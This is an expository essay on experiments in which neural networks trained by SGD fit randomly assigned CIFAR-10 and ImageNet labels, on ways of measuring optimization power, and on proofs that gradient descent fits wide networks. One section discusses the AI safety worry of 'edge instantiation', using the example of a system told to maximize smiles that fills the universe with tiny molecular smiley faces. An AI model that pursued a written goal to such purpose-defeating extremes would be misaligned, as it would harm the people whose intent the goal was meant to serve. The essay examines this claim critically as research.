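# What fitting random labels shows about the strength of gradient descent

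## The claim that training can optimize anything, and the terms needed to test it

Neural networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method for adjusting the numbers inside them, can reproduce labels that experimenters assigned to images at random. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) found that several ordinary image-recognition networks reproduced all or almost all such labels, and could also fit images made of noise, without changing the training settings.

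Researchers often cite this result as evidence about the training method. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) write in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* that it demonstrated the power of SGD as an optimizer, and they call SGD and its relatives "excellent optimisers". Some writers on AI safety go further and argue that if training strongly optimizes whatever objective it receives, it should also find solutions that satisfy the objective but defeat its purpose. Zhang and colleagues themselves made the more modest claim that optimization stays "empirically easy" on random labels. That could be because the optimizer is powerful or because the problem is easy.

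### A ten-class image classifier

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs, each belonging to one of ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. Experimenters usually train on 50,000 of them and hold back the other 10,000. A classifier is any function that takes an image and returns a class.

The smallest network that Zhang and colleagues trained on these photographs takes images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, or 2,352 numbers per image. Each of 512 units multiplies every number by its own weight, adds the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. Ten output units, one per class, then combine the 512 results in the same way but keep negative totals. The network's answer is the class with the highest total. Counting the constants, the network has 1,209,866 adjustable weights, or about 24 for every training image.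 Researchers call a network overparameterized when it has more weights than it needs to fit its training examples.

Training requires a measure of how wrong the network is. The usual procedure turns the ten scores into probabilities that add up to one. The penalty for an image is −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct class. If the network gives every class a probability of 0.1, the penalty is ln 10, or about 2.30, on each image. If it gives the correct class 0.99, the penalty is about 0.01. The training loss is the average penalty over the 50,000 training images, and the training error is the share of those images that the network gets wrong.

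Training error can be zero without the training loss being near its lowest value, because an image counts as correct whenever its class has the highest probability, even if that probability is only 0.11 and the penalty is about 2.21. The error also can't guide small adjustments to the weights, because a tiny change almost always leaves the number of mistakes unchanged. The loss changes smoothly, so training reduces the loss in the expectation that the error will fall too.

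SGD begins with random weights and repeats one step many times. It takes a small random batch of training images, computes the gradient of the loss on that batch (the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise the loss fastest), and moves the weights a little the opposite way. In the notation of *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), slightly simplified, the rule is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η Σ ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ)

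where θₜ stands for all the weights at step t, ℓᵢ for the penalty on image i, ∇ for the gradient, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The sum runs over the images in the batch. With batches of 100, SGD needs 500 steps to go through the 50,000 images once, and a full training run goes through them many times. In the random-label experiments each image keeps the same random label on every pass, so there is a fixed list for the network to fit.

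### Which loss, and which minimum

Classifiers are built to label new images, so the quantity that matters in practice is the population loss, the expected penalty on fresh examples from the source of the training data. It depends on an unknown distribution, so experimenters estimate it from images they held out of training. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) use the same ten-class example to define two corresponding measures of mistakes. These are the error on the training sample, which can be counted directly, and the probability of misclassifying a new image.

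Training loss and population loss diverge when labels are random. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of the experiment in which a picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane". If new images also get random labels from the ten classes, every classifier is wrong on 90% of them on average. The lowest possible population loss is then ln 10, and a network achieves it only by giving every class a probability of one tenth, since favouring any class raises the expected loss. A network trained to near-zero loss on random labels is therefore far from the optimum of the population loss, so a claim that SGD is a good optimizer has to specify which loss it minimizes.

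A global minimum is a setting of the weights that gives the lowest training loss the network can reach. At a local minimum, every small change to the weights raises the loss, although a distant setting may give a lower one. SGD uses only the slope at the current weights, so one might expect it to get stuck at a local minimum. Golikov (2019), in *An essay on optimization mystery of deep learning*, calls it surprising that a local method avoids bad local minima of the training loss.

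The random-label experiment has one advantage as a test of optimization, which is that the best possible loss is known beforehand. This isn't true of most objectives. Penalties are never negative, so a training loss of zero is a global minimum. With the penalty −ln p, the loss can approach zero but never reaches it, because p is always less than one.

There may be very many global minima. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of an image's features. When there are more features than images, and no image's features are a weighted sum of the other images' features, infinitely many weight settings reproduce every training label exactly. Researchers call this interpolation. All these settings have a training loss of zero, but they can give different predictions for every new image. So knowing that SGD reached a global minimum tells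 us the solution's training loss but not which solution it is.

Whether a good setting exists is also a separate question from whether the search finds it. Sterkenburg and colleagues treat these as the problems of representation (which functions the network can express) and optimization (how the algorithm selects among them). A network might be able to express a perfect fit that SGD never finds. Zhang and colleagues use "effective capacity" informally for the set of functions that the whole training procedure can reach, given its algorithm and computing budget. Their experiments measure this set, so people read them as evidence about SGD and not only about the size of networks.

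### Optimization power needs a baseline

Optimization power is how far a search procedure gets on an objective compared with a stated baseline, such as drawing the weights at random. The best-known attempt to quantify it is *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008), which defines it in bits as −log₂ P, where P is the probability that a random selection from the possible outcomes would do at least as well as the outcome achieved. *How to measure optimisation power* discusses the example of a result that random selection would match once in a million tries, which scores 19.9 bits.

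Random guessing could serve as the baseline for the classifier. The chance of guessing all 50,000 labels correctly is 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, so a perfect fit scores about 166,000 bits. Drawing weights at random gives the same probability when averaged over all labellings, because any fixed set of answers has that chance of matching a random labelling. For a particular labelling, the probability could be very different.

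The figure of 166,000 bits measures how small the target is within the space of outcomes, but not how hard the target was to reach. A clerk who copies the list of labels into a table, one entry per image, also fits the labels perfectly and gets the same 166,000 bits against random guessing.

Readers of the original proposal raised this difficulty early. One commented that a procedure that climbs a single hill seems weaker than one that finds the highest of many peaks, even when both end at equally improbable points. Another objected that the measure ignores the number of trials. Yudkowsky answered the comment about hills by saying that he was measuring how improbable the result was, not the effort behind it. *How to measure optimisation power* adds that "a million random tries" has no definite meaning until someone says what is being tried. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review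 of several proposals, includes a default distribution over outcomes in its set-up.

How strong SGD looks on random labels depends a good deal on the comparison, and no one comparison can replace the others. SGD looks extraordinary compared with random guessing. Comparing it with other search methods on the same network would test whether it does something they cannot, and comparing across problems would test whether fitting random labels was hard.

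### Edge instantiation

The AI safety literature calls the worry about extreme solutions "edge instantiation". Yudkowsky's Arbital article of that name defines it as a hypothesized problem for advanced AI systems, in which the highest-scoring outcome for most goals that people might try to write down or teach lies at an edge of the space of solutions and looks like a "weird extreme" to the people who set the goal.

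The article's example starts with a proposal by the researcher Bill Hibbard to give AI systems the goal of making humans smile, using pictures of smiling people as training material. Yudkowsky replied that a sufficiently capable system would fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces, because the goal rewards the number of smiles without limiting their size, and smaller smiles allow more of them. Arbital credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general point that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push unconstrained features to extreme values. In a reply that Yudkowsky quotes in *Magical Categories*, Hibbard rejected the example. He argued that any system intelligent enough to pose the danger would recognize human expressions too well to mistake a molecular picture for one.

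The definition describes a systematic pull towards extremes, not just ambiguity. A system that picked at random among everything that technically counts as a smile might return something odd, but nothing would drive it to the smallest possible face. Capping the score may not remove this pull. Arbital argues that even when a goal can only be achieved or not achieved, a system that maximizes its expected score could still take extreme measures to raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.

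### Four claims of rising strength

People who cite the random-label result may have any of these in mind:

1. Observed fit: SGD fits the labels in the experiments that researchers have run.
2. Arbitrary labels: SGD fits any labelling of a data set that is small relative to the network.
3. Any objective: SGD comes close to the optimum of any objective.
4. Extreme solutions: SGD finds the extreme solutions that edge instantiation concerns.

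Establishing observed fit requires reports of the training error on named networks and data sets, assurance that the random labels stayed the same throughout, and reruns by other people under somewhat different conditions. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), for instance, describes a rerun that used a constant learning rate because the changing rate in the original experiments might make the results harder to interpret.

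The claim about arbitrary labels covers every possible labelling, but an experimenter can try only a handful of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign ten labels to 50,000 images. Random draws are good evidence about typical labellings but poor evidence about rare ones, including any that an adversary might construct to defeat SGD. Covering every labelling requires a proof about the search as well as the network because, as *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2018) points out, the existence of weights that fit the data does not explain why training finds them. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (Du, 2018) describes the puzzle as training reaching zero loss "even if the labels are arbitrary".

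The condition about size needs measurements too. In the 2026 rerun, one of the networks, an LSTM (a design for sequences such as text), lacked the capacity to memorize all its data. The measurements should show how much data a given network can memorize, and whether SGD fails to fit the data before reaching that limit. Identical images with different labels are an exception, because no classifier of any size can fit both labels.

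Evidence that training can optimize any objective has to cover more than fixed lists of labels. Other objectives include population loss and the average score of a game-playing program whose own moves determine which situations it meets next. For each kind of objective, one would want to find the optimum independently of SGD and then measure how far short SGD falls. Often nobody knows the optimum, and the best alternative is to compare SGD with other methods or a mathematical bound. A defender of the claim must also say which objectives count. SGD needs a slope to follow, and the training error of the example classifier is flat almost everywhere, so the defender must either exclude such objectives or allow a smooth substitute. If "any" is taken literally, a single clear failure would disprove the claim. Testing a version limited to the objectives that developers use would require a survey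 of successes and failures across them.

If ordinary solutions score almost as well as bizarre ones, SGD could come close to the optimum without ever producing the kind of bizarre solution that edge instantiation refers to. A test of the claim about extreme solutions therefore needs an objective with a recognizable purpose, an ordinary solution that serves that purpose, and an extreme solution that scores higher but doesn't serve it. The network must be able to express both solutions. The experimenter would then have to show that SGD moves towards the extreme solution because it scores higher, since a network can also behave strangely when training has failed.

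## Experiments that replace labels or images with noise

The evidence that SGD fits random labels begins with experiments that Zhang and colleagues published in 2016. They were studying generalization, a trained network's ability to classify images it hasn't seen before. Researchers had proposed several theories to explain it, and Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether those theories could be used to distinguish a network that generalizes from one that doesn't.

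The experiments adapt a method from statistics, the randomization test. A statistician who wants to know whether a drug is related to recovery can reassign the labels "drug" and "placebo" to the patients at random, recompute the difference in recovery rates, and repeat this many times. The shuffling destroys any relation between drug and recovery but leaves everything else about the patients unchanged, so the shuffled results show what differences to expect by chance. The experiments trained each network on photographs with their true classes, and again, with the same training method, on the same photographs with random classes. Nothing learned from random classes can help classify new images. A theory that explains generalization by the network, the training method and the images alone predicts the same result for both runs, so it must be wrong about at least one of the runs.

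### Six versions of the data

Zhang and colleagues compared six conditions:

- True labels: the original data.
- Partially corrupted labels: each image has a probability p of receiving a class drawn at random.
- Random labels: every image receives a class drawn at random.
- Shuffled pixels: one random rearrangement of the pixels, the same for every training and test image.
- Random pixels: a separate random rearrangement for each image.
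- Gaussian noise: pixels drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the original images.

With ten classes, about a tenth of the random labels match the true class by chance. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) explains why these matches have to stay. If they were removed, the label "cat" would imply that the picture doesn't show a cat, and a network could learn to recognize cats and rule out that label for them. With the matches left in, the picture gives no information about its label on average, so the network has to memorize it.

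The CIFAR-10 experiments used four network designs. Two were smaller versions of Inception and AlexNet, well-known image classifiers. Both are convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image and so respond to patterns among neighbouring pixels. The other two were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. One MLP has a single hidden layer of 512 units and is the example classifier described earlier, and the other has three such layers. The experiments also included Inception without batch normalization, a step that rescales each layer's outputs within every batch and helps to stabilize training.

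All these networks learned by SGD with momentum, which adds 0.9 times the previous step to each new one, so steps in a consistent direction grow larger. The learning rate started at 0.1 for Inception and 0.01 for the others, and shrank by 5% after each epoch (one pass through the training images). Most runs on random data used no explicit regularizers, which are additions to training that discourage a network from fitting accidental details of its training set. The other settings were the same as for true labels, so the results don't depend on a search for settings that suit noise.

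### How well the networks fit random labels

The accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent and without regularizers, were as follows.

| Network | Weights | Training, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, true labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 9.78 |
| Small Inception, no batch normalization | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 82.00 | 10.12 |
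| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 99.82 | 76.07 | 9.86 |
| Three-layer MLP | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 10.48 |
| One-layer MLP | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 99.34 | 50.51 | 10.61 |

The paper reports that AlexNet and both MLPs reached zero training loss on random labels, but two of these networks misclassified some training images. AlexNet reached 99.82% training accuracy, getting about 90 of the 50,000 images wrong, and the one-layer MLP got about 330 wrong. Both had fitted the true labels completely. Test accuracy after training on random labels stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing.

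Zhang and colleagues then trained the full-sized Inception V3 on ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes. Without regularizers, the network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels and 99.53% on the true ones. It therefore misclassified about 61,500 training images with random labels, compared with about 6,000 with true labels. The researchers had not tuned any settings for the random labels and thought that some tuning would probably bring the accuracy to 100%, but they did not report trying it. The common summary that SGD fits random labels perfectly is therefore accurate for several of the CIFAR-10 networks, but not for the ImageNet run.

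Other groups have confirmed the CIFAR-10 result with other networks. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) trained two more convolutional networks, ResNet18 and VGG11, to zero training error on random labels, on CIFAR-10 and on two data sets with more classes.

Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested how much fitting random labels depends on the labels staying fixed. They added an extra output layer to a network and trained that layer to predict a random label for each image, while the rest of the network learned the true classes. With fixed labels, the extra layer predicted the random label correctly for about 70% of the ImageNet training images. When they drew new labels every epoch, its accuracy stayed at chance.

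### How quickly they fit noise

Zhang and colleagues varied the fraction of CIFAR-10 training labels that they replaced with random ones. At every level they tried, the networks fitted the training labels perfectly, but test error rose steadily with the level of corruption and approached 90%, the error rate of guessing. At intermediate levels, a network therefore learned from the remaining true labels while also memorizing the false ones.

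Training took longer as corruption increased, though the paper reports that going from true to fully random labels lengthened it by only "a small constant factor". Most of the delay came in the first few epochs, when the loss on random labels hardly moved. It then fell quickly. With true labels, a step that improves the answer for one picture of a cat tends to improve it for other cats too. Random labels lack this agreement at first, so the network makes progress only after seeing the same arbitrary pairings several times.

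Inception began to fit noise images sooner than real photographs with random labels. The authors suggest that noise images may be easier to tell apart. Two photographs of white aeroplanes against a blue sky are similar, so if one is randomly labelled "frog" and the other "truck", the network must find some small difference between them and magnify it. Two images of independent Gaussian noise with 2,352 values each are almost uncorrelated, with a correlation typically only about 0.02 above or below zero.

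The authors offered this explanation tentatively and did not test it. Later results conflict on whether networks generally fit noise images quickly. Krueger (2017), in *Deep Nets Don't Learn via Memorization*, found that networks converged sooner on random inputs and later on random labels. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found that training took longer when they replaced images with Gaussian noise. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, needed wider networks for random pixels than for random labels. An early start is therefore weak evidence that the whole task is easier.

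### What the authors concluded

One of the theories under test uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit coin flips. Take n images and two possible labels, +1 and −1. For a class of functions H, the empirical Rademacher complexity is

R̂ₙ(H) = E [ sup over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

where each σᵢ is a coin flip with value +1 or −1, h(xᵢ) is the label that function h gives to image i, and E averages over all the coin flips. The product σᵢ h(xᵢ) is 1 when the function matches the flip and −1 when it doesn't. "Sup" picks the best function in the class for each set of flips. A class with only one function scores zero, because that function is right half the time on average. A class that can match every possible set of flips scores 1.

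With high probability, every function in the class has an error on new images no greater than the sum of its training error, the Rademacher complexity, and a term that shrinks as n grows. If the complexity is small, good performance on the training images carries over to new ones. If it is close to 1, the bound is about 100% or higher, which is uninformative because an error rate can never exceed 100%.

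Zhang and colleagues argued that networks which fit random labels perfectly should have a complexity close to 1, so the guarantee can't explain why the networks do well on real photographs. Their experiments used ten or 1,000 classes, but they considered it straightforward to extend them to two. They made a similar argument against uniform stability, a measure of how much replacing one training example can change what an algorithm learns. Uniform stability depends on the algorithm and not on the labels, so it is the same for the run that generalizes and the run that doesn't.

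Rademacher complexity is defined using the best function in the class, whereas the experiments use the function SGD finds. Becker and colleagues list this among the approximations in the comparison, along with the move to many classes and the small number of random labellings that anyone can try. Using SGD's function does no harm when SGD succeeds, because the best function must fit at least as well. A successful run therefore shows that the network can express a fit and that SGD can find it. When SGD fails, a better function may still exist, so we can't tell from the failure alone whether the network was unable to express a fit or SGD was unable to find one.

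SGD reduced the training loss without much trouble on both versions of the data, but only training on the true labels led to good performance on new images. The paper ends by concluding that the reasons why optimization is easy in practice "must be different from the true cause of generalization". In slides and a poster for the 2017 conference, Zhang and colleagues wrote more bluntly that optimization is "easy for deep learning", but the experiments were not designed to explain why.

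### Weight decay and dropout

Zhang and colleagues repeated some runs with weight decay, which adds a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, and with dropout, which sets a random selection of a layer's outputs to zero at each step. They did this because we could learn little about how people train networks in practice if training could fit noise only with every regularizer switched off.

With each network's default weight decay, small Inception and the three-layer MLP still fitted the random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly, and the one-layer MLP reached 99.21% training accuracy. AlexNet failed to converge, although it had reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels with weight decay. Random labels therefore made SGD fail on a network that it had trained easily with true labels. This is the clearest failure in the paper, but discussions of the result seldom mention it.

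The failure to fit the labels with weight decay has two possible explanations. Weight decay penalizes large weights, and fitting arbitrary labels may require them. The minimum of the new objective may therefore leave many labels wrong, so SGD could reach it without fitting them. The other possibility is that some setting of the weights fits the labels and gives a lower value of the objective, but SGD did not find it. Telling the two apart requires the lowest possible value of the loss plus the penalty, which the paper doesn't report.

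On ImageNet, training accuracy on random labels was 87.81% with weight decay alone and 91.18% with both weight decay and dropout. The first figure is less of a drop than it appears, because weight decay alone also lowered training accuracy on true labels to 90.60%. Oddly, the network fitted random labels better when a second regularizer was added. A mislabelled run may be part of the explanation, since the conference materials from Zhang and colleagues list dropout alone for the run that the paper describes as weight decay alone. Whichever description is right, the network still fitted most of more than a million random labels despite regularization.

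Stronger regularization has a larger effect. Arpit and colleagues trained a small AlexNet-style network on CIFAR-10 with many different amounts of dropout, weight decay, added noise and other regularizers, once with true labels and once with random ones. They compared the final training accuracy on random labels with the best accuracy on held-out real photographs. In well-chosen amounts, some regularizers considerably reduced the fit to random labels while lowering accuracy on real data only slightly. Dropout was the most effective, especially when combined with adversarial training, which adds slightly altered images that the network gets wrong. Arpit and colleagues describe the effect mainly as slowing memorization, so longer training might have recovered some of the lost accuracy on random labels.

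Becker and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on ImageNet with wrong labels on 10% of the training images. They increased the weight decay step by step, and at the strongest settings the network fitted almost none of the wrong labels. Together, these experiments show that networks often fit noise under moderate regularization, and that developers can prevent this by using a stronger kind of regularization or more of it.

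### Random labels on altered images

Data augmentation is another common regularizer. It alters every image anew in each epoch, perhaps by cropping, mirroring or rotating it, and leaves the label unchanged. This makes memorization harder because the network never trains on exactly the same picture twice.

An appendix to the 2016 paper by Zhang and colleagues reports two runs that combine random labels with augmentation, both using small Inception on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy was 99.93% with random cropping, and 99.28% with random mirroring and rotations of up to 25 degrees. These figures are averages over the altered images, taken as the network trained on them, so they measure something slightly different from accuracy on a fixed set. The paper's main tables include no such runs, and some later researchers took this to mean that nobody had tried it. Anagnostidis and colleagues, for example,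 write that the original study left augmentation out.

For the runs with data augmentation, the authors changed the settings by training for more epochs and raising a decay factor from 0.95 to 0.999. The appendix calls it the "weight decay factor", but they probably meant the learning rate decay factor, which the paper elsewhere gives as 0.95. After 100 epochs, a factor of 0.95 leaves less than 1% of the original learning rate, while 0.999 leaves about 90%. SGD fitted random labels under augmentation with the help of these new settings, so the claim that no adjustment was necessary applies only to the runs without augmentation.

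Anagnostidis and colleagues used more aggressive augmentation, which combined crops, mirroring, colour changes, conversion to grey, and blends of pairs of images and their labels. Their networks still learned the random label of every original training image. But the training loss of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 did not improve for about 3,000 epochs before it began to fall rapidly. An experimenter training for the usual number of epochs would have stopped long before then and reported that the network failed to fit the labels.

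The networks probably succeeded because all the altered versions of an image shared one label. A network that learns to ignore the alterations has only 50,000 items to memorize, however many versions it sees. To test this, the authors made a fixed number of altered copies of each image and gave every copy its own random label. The task became harder as the number of copies grew, until the network could not fit the labels within 980,000 steps.

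Augmentation also changed what the networks learned. The researchers used the inner-layer outputs of a ResNet18 that had memorized random labels to find the 20 training photographs most similar to each test photograph. They then predicted the test photograph's class from the true classes of those 20. The predictions were correct for 76.2% of test photographs after training with augmentation and 12.4% after training without it. Both networks had fitted their random labels completely, so training accuracy alone would not have distinguished them.

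### A few pairings and no measure of difficulty

Zhang and colleagues tested four network designs and one variant on CIFAR-10, with 24 to 35 weights per training image, and one design on ImageNet. They report one accuracy per setting and don't say how much it would vary over new draws of the labels. The later experiments on more networks make it unlikely that the CIFAR-10 result was an accident of one design or one draw, but these networks are still mostly image classifiers with plenty of weights for the number of images.

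The experiments also don't measure how hard the task was. The only point of comparison is training time on true labels, which may have been easy to fit as well. Because accuracy can't exceed 100%, a perfect score doesn't distinguish an optimizer that barely managed the task from one that could have done much more. Where the networks fell short of 100%, as on ImageNet, the cause could be the optimizer, the training time or the size of the network. The experiments did not test any other search method on the same networks.

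Fitting random labels may not have been very hard. The paper proves that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can represent any labelling of n images of d numbers each, which is 102,352 weights for CIFAR-10 at the image size used here. It also describes a much simpler way to fit arbitrary labels. This method predicts each training image's label as a weighted sum of its similarities to all the training images, including itself. Finding the weights means solving n linear equations in n unknowns, and if the equations are independent, there is an exact solution for every labelling. Zhang and colleagues solved the equations for MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, in under three minutes on a workstation with 24 processor cores. They used the true labels, but the similarities depend only on the images, so random labels would have taken about as much computation.

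## Proofs that a network can fit any labels and that gradient descent gets there

Training can fit a set of labels only if suitable weights exist and gradient descent finds them. Mathematicians have proved both for wide networks. The existence proof is short and needs little more than school algebra. The proofs that gradient descent finds such weights came about two years later, and most apply only to networks far wider than those in the random-label experiments.

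### A network with 2n + d weights

Zhang and colleagues prove their result about 2n + d weights by constructing a two-layer network that fits any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The network computes

c(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ max(a·x − bⱼ, 0)

where j runs over n hidden units. The expression a·x multiplies each number in the input by a weight from the list a and adds up the products. All the hidden units share this list and differ only in their thresholds: unit j outputs zero until a·x rises above bⱼ. The network therefore has d weights in a, n thresholds and n output weights wⱼ.

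The proof begins by choosing a so that a·x is different for every input. Almost any a works, because two distinct inputs get the same value only if a is perpendicular to the difference between them. We then sort the inputs by this value and put one threshold just below each value. The lowest input activates only one unit, the next activates two, and so on. We can therefore solve for the output weights one at a time.

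Suppose the inputs are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, with a = 1, thresholds 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and labels 1, −1 and 1. The output weights must satisfy

0.5w₁ = 1

1.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ = −1

2.5w₁ + 1.5w₂ + 0.5w₃ = 1

The first equation gives w₁ = 2. The second becomes 3 + 0.5w₂ = −1, so w₂ = −8. The third becomes 5 − 12 + 0.5w₃ = 1, so w₃ = 16. Each equation adds one new unknown, multiplied by a positive number, so there is a solution for any labels on the right.

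The fitted function swings widely between the inputs, reaching 2 at x = 1.5 and −4 at x = 2.5, although all the labels are 1 or −1.

For the ImageNet experiment, with images of 299 by 299 pixels, the construction needs about 2.8 million weights. The network that Zhang and colleagues used had far more, about 24 million according to Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022) in *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*.

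The construction needs one hidden unit per example, or 50,000 units for CIFAR-10. The one-layer network in the experiments had only 512, so the theorem doesn't prove that this network could fit every labelling, even though it has almost twelve times as many weights as the construction. Zhang and colleagues also describe a deeper version for n examples, with k layers of about n/k units each.

### More unknowns than equations

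Once a and the thresholds are fixed, fitting the labels means solving n linear equations for the output weights. If the network has more hidden units than examples, there are more unknowns than equations and usually infinitely many solutions.

The simplest case is the equation w₁ + w₂ = 1. Gradient descent on the squared error solves it easily because the loss is convex, so every local minimum is global. Starting from w₁ = w₂ = 0, every step changes both weights by the same amount, so both end at ½. The equation is just as easy to solve with any other number in place of the 1. Zhang and colleagues point out that in larger systems, SGD starting from zero only adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. If it fits the labels, it therefore arrives at the solution whose weights have the smallest sum of squares.

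Few people would take success on such a system, or on a network in which only the output layer learns, as a sign of a powerful optimizer. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, by Simon Du and three colleagues, notes that training the output layer on top of a fixed first layer is a convex problem, and that its minimum has zero loss if the network is wide enough. The experiments also trained the hidden layers, which makes the loss non-convex, so a proof was needed that gradient descent still works.

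### How a step on one example changes the others

The proof follows the network's outputs instead of its weights. Let uᵢ be the network's output on example i, yᵢ the label, and θ the list of all the weights. The squared loss is ½ Σ (uᵢ − yᵢ)². If gradient descent takes very small steps, the weights change at the rate

dθ/dt = −Σⱼ (uⱼ − yⱼ) ∇uⱼ

where ∇uⱼ lists how strongly each weight affects the output on example j. The output on example i changes at the rate ∇uᵢ · dθ/dt. Substituting the first expression into the second gives

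duᵢ/dt = −Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ (uⱼ − yⱼ), with Hᵢⱼ = ∇uᵢ · ∇uⱼ

or, for all the examples together, du/dt = −H(u − y). The matrix H is the tangent kernel. Its entry Hᵢⱼ is large when the same weights push the outputs on examples i and j in the same direction, so that correcting one example also moves the other.

Multiplying some patterns of error across the examples by H changes their size but not their shape. These patterns are the eigenvectors of H, and the factor λ by which H multiplies each one is its eigenvalue. If H stays constant during training, an error with such a pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt). Every possible set of errors is a sum of these patterns, so the total error shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λ_min t), where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue.

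When H is constant, it depends on the inputs and the starting weights, but not on the labels. If its smallest eigenvalue is above zero, the training loss goes to zero for every labelling. The smallest eigenvalue can be above zero only if the network has at least as many weights as numbers to fit, because H can't have more non-zero eigenvalues than the network has weights. With ten outputs for each of 50,000 images, there are 500,000 numbers to fit, and the 512-unit network has about 2.4 weights for each of them.

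### Two examples that resemble each other

Suppose there are only two training examples, and the tangent kernel is

H = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

The outputs on both examples start at zero. A step that raises one output by 1 also raises the other by 0.8.

If both labels are 1, training on each example raises its own output at rate 1 and its neighbour's at rate 0.8, so both errors shrink at rate 1.8. If the labels are 1 and −1, training on each example moves its neighbour's output away from the correct label, so the errors shrink at a rate of only 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Reducing the error to 1% of its starting value takes about 2.6 units of time with agreeing labels and 23 with opposite labels, nine times as long.

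This is why random labels are slow to fit. With ten classes, two photographs that look alike get different random labels nine times out of ten, so most of each correction cancels out.

If the off-diagonal entries are 0.01 instead of 0.8, the two rates are 1.01 and 0.99, and opposite labels take almost no longer to fit than matching ones. Independent noise images are close to this case, which is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' explanation of why fitting starts early on noise. The argument is only rough for a full data set, because many small correlations can add up over 50,000 images, and the tangent kernel of a convolutional network depends on more than the correlation between whole images.

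At the other extreme, two identical inputs make all four entries equal to 1. The rate for opposite labels is then zero, so both outputs stay at zero.

### The theorem for two layers

All this assumed that H stays constant, but H changes as the weights change. Du and colleagues proved that in a wide enough two-layer network it changes too little to matter. Their network has m hidden units with random starting weights, and gradient descent trains only the hidden layer, though they prove a similar result for training both. The inputs have length one, no two of them are parallel, and the labels are bounded but otherwise arbitrary.

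In this network, Hᵢⱼ is the dot product xᵢ·xⱼ, which measures how similar the two inputs are, multiplied by the fraction of hidden units that are active on both. In a very wide network with random weights, this fraction approaches a fixed value that depends only on the angle between the inputs, so H approaches a fixed matrix H∞. The smallest eigenvalue of H∞, λ₀, is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. If we rescale H∞ so that its diagonal entries are 1, the entry for two images with a correlation of about 0.92 is 0.8, as in the example above, and the entry for two noise images with a correlation of 0.02 is about 0.01.

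The difficulty in the proof is an apparent circularity. The error shrinks quickly as long as H stays close to its starting value, and H stays close as long as the weights don't move far. But whether the weights move far depends on how quickly the error shrinks. Width resolves this:

- If every hidden unit's weights stay within a distance of about δλ₀/n² of where they started, few units switch on or off for any input, and the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above λ₀/2. Here δ is the probability of failure that one is willing to accept.
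- While the eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2, the error shrinks exponentially. No unit's weights then move further than √n · ‖y − u(0)‖ / (√m · λ₀), where ‖y − u(0)‖ is the size of the starting error.
- The second distance shrinks as m grows. Once it is smaller than the first, the weights can never leave the region in which the argument holds.

Comparing the two distances gives the width condition: m must be at least of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³). With probability at least 1 − δ, gradient descent with a small enough step size η then satisfies

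‖u(k) − y‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ₀/2)ᵏ ‖u(0) − y‖²

after k steps. So the claim that gradient descent fits arbitrary labels is a theorem for such networks, and it covers labellings that an adversary has chosen as well as random ones.

*A Comparative Analysis of the Optimization and Generalization Property* (2019) describes a small numerical check on a similar network with 10,000 hidden units, trained on 50 random points with random labels between −1 and 1. Gradient descent reduced the error exponentially from all six starting scales tested. The network had 200 hidden units per example, which made this an unusually favourable case. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) includes a version of the theorem for shallow networks.

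### The theorem for deep networks

Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, extended the result to networks with many layers. They assume that every two training inputs are some minimum distance apart and that the width is at least a sufficiently large polynomial in the number of examples, the number of layers and the inverse of that distance. Starting from random weights, both gradient descent and SGD then reach any chosen training loss with high probability. The number of steps is polynomial in the same quantities and grows only with the logarithm of the inverse of the target loss. For classification with the −ln p penalty, they prove that gradient descent reaches 100% training accuracy. The theory also covers convolutional and residual networks, which are closer to those in the experiments.

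They prove that, within a certain distance of the random starting weights, the squared length of the gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the loss. The gradient can therefore be zero only where the loss is zero, so this region has no bad local minima. They also prove that a small enough step against the gradient lowers the loss, even though units of this type put kinks in the loss function. Finally, they show that the weights fit the labels before leaving the region.

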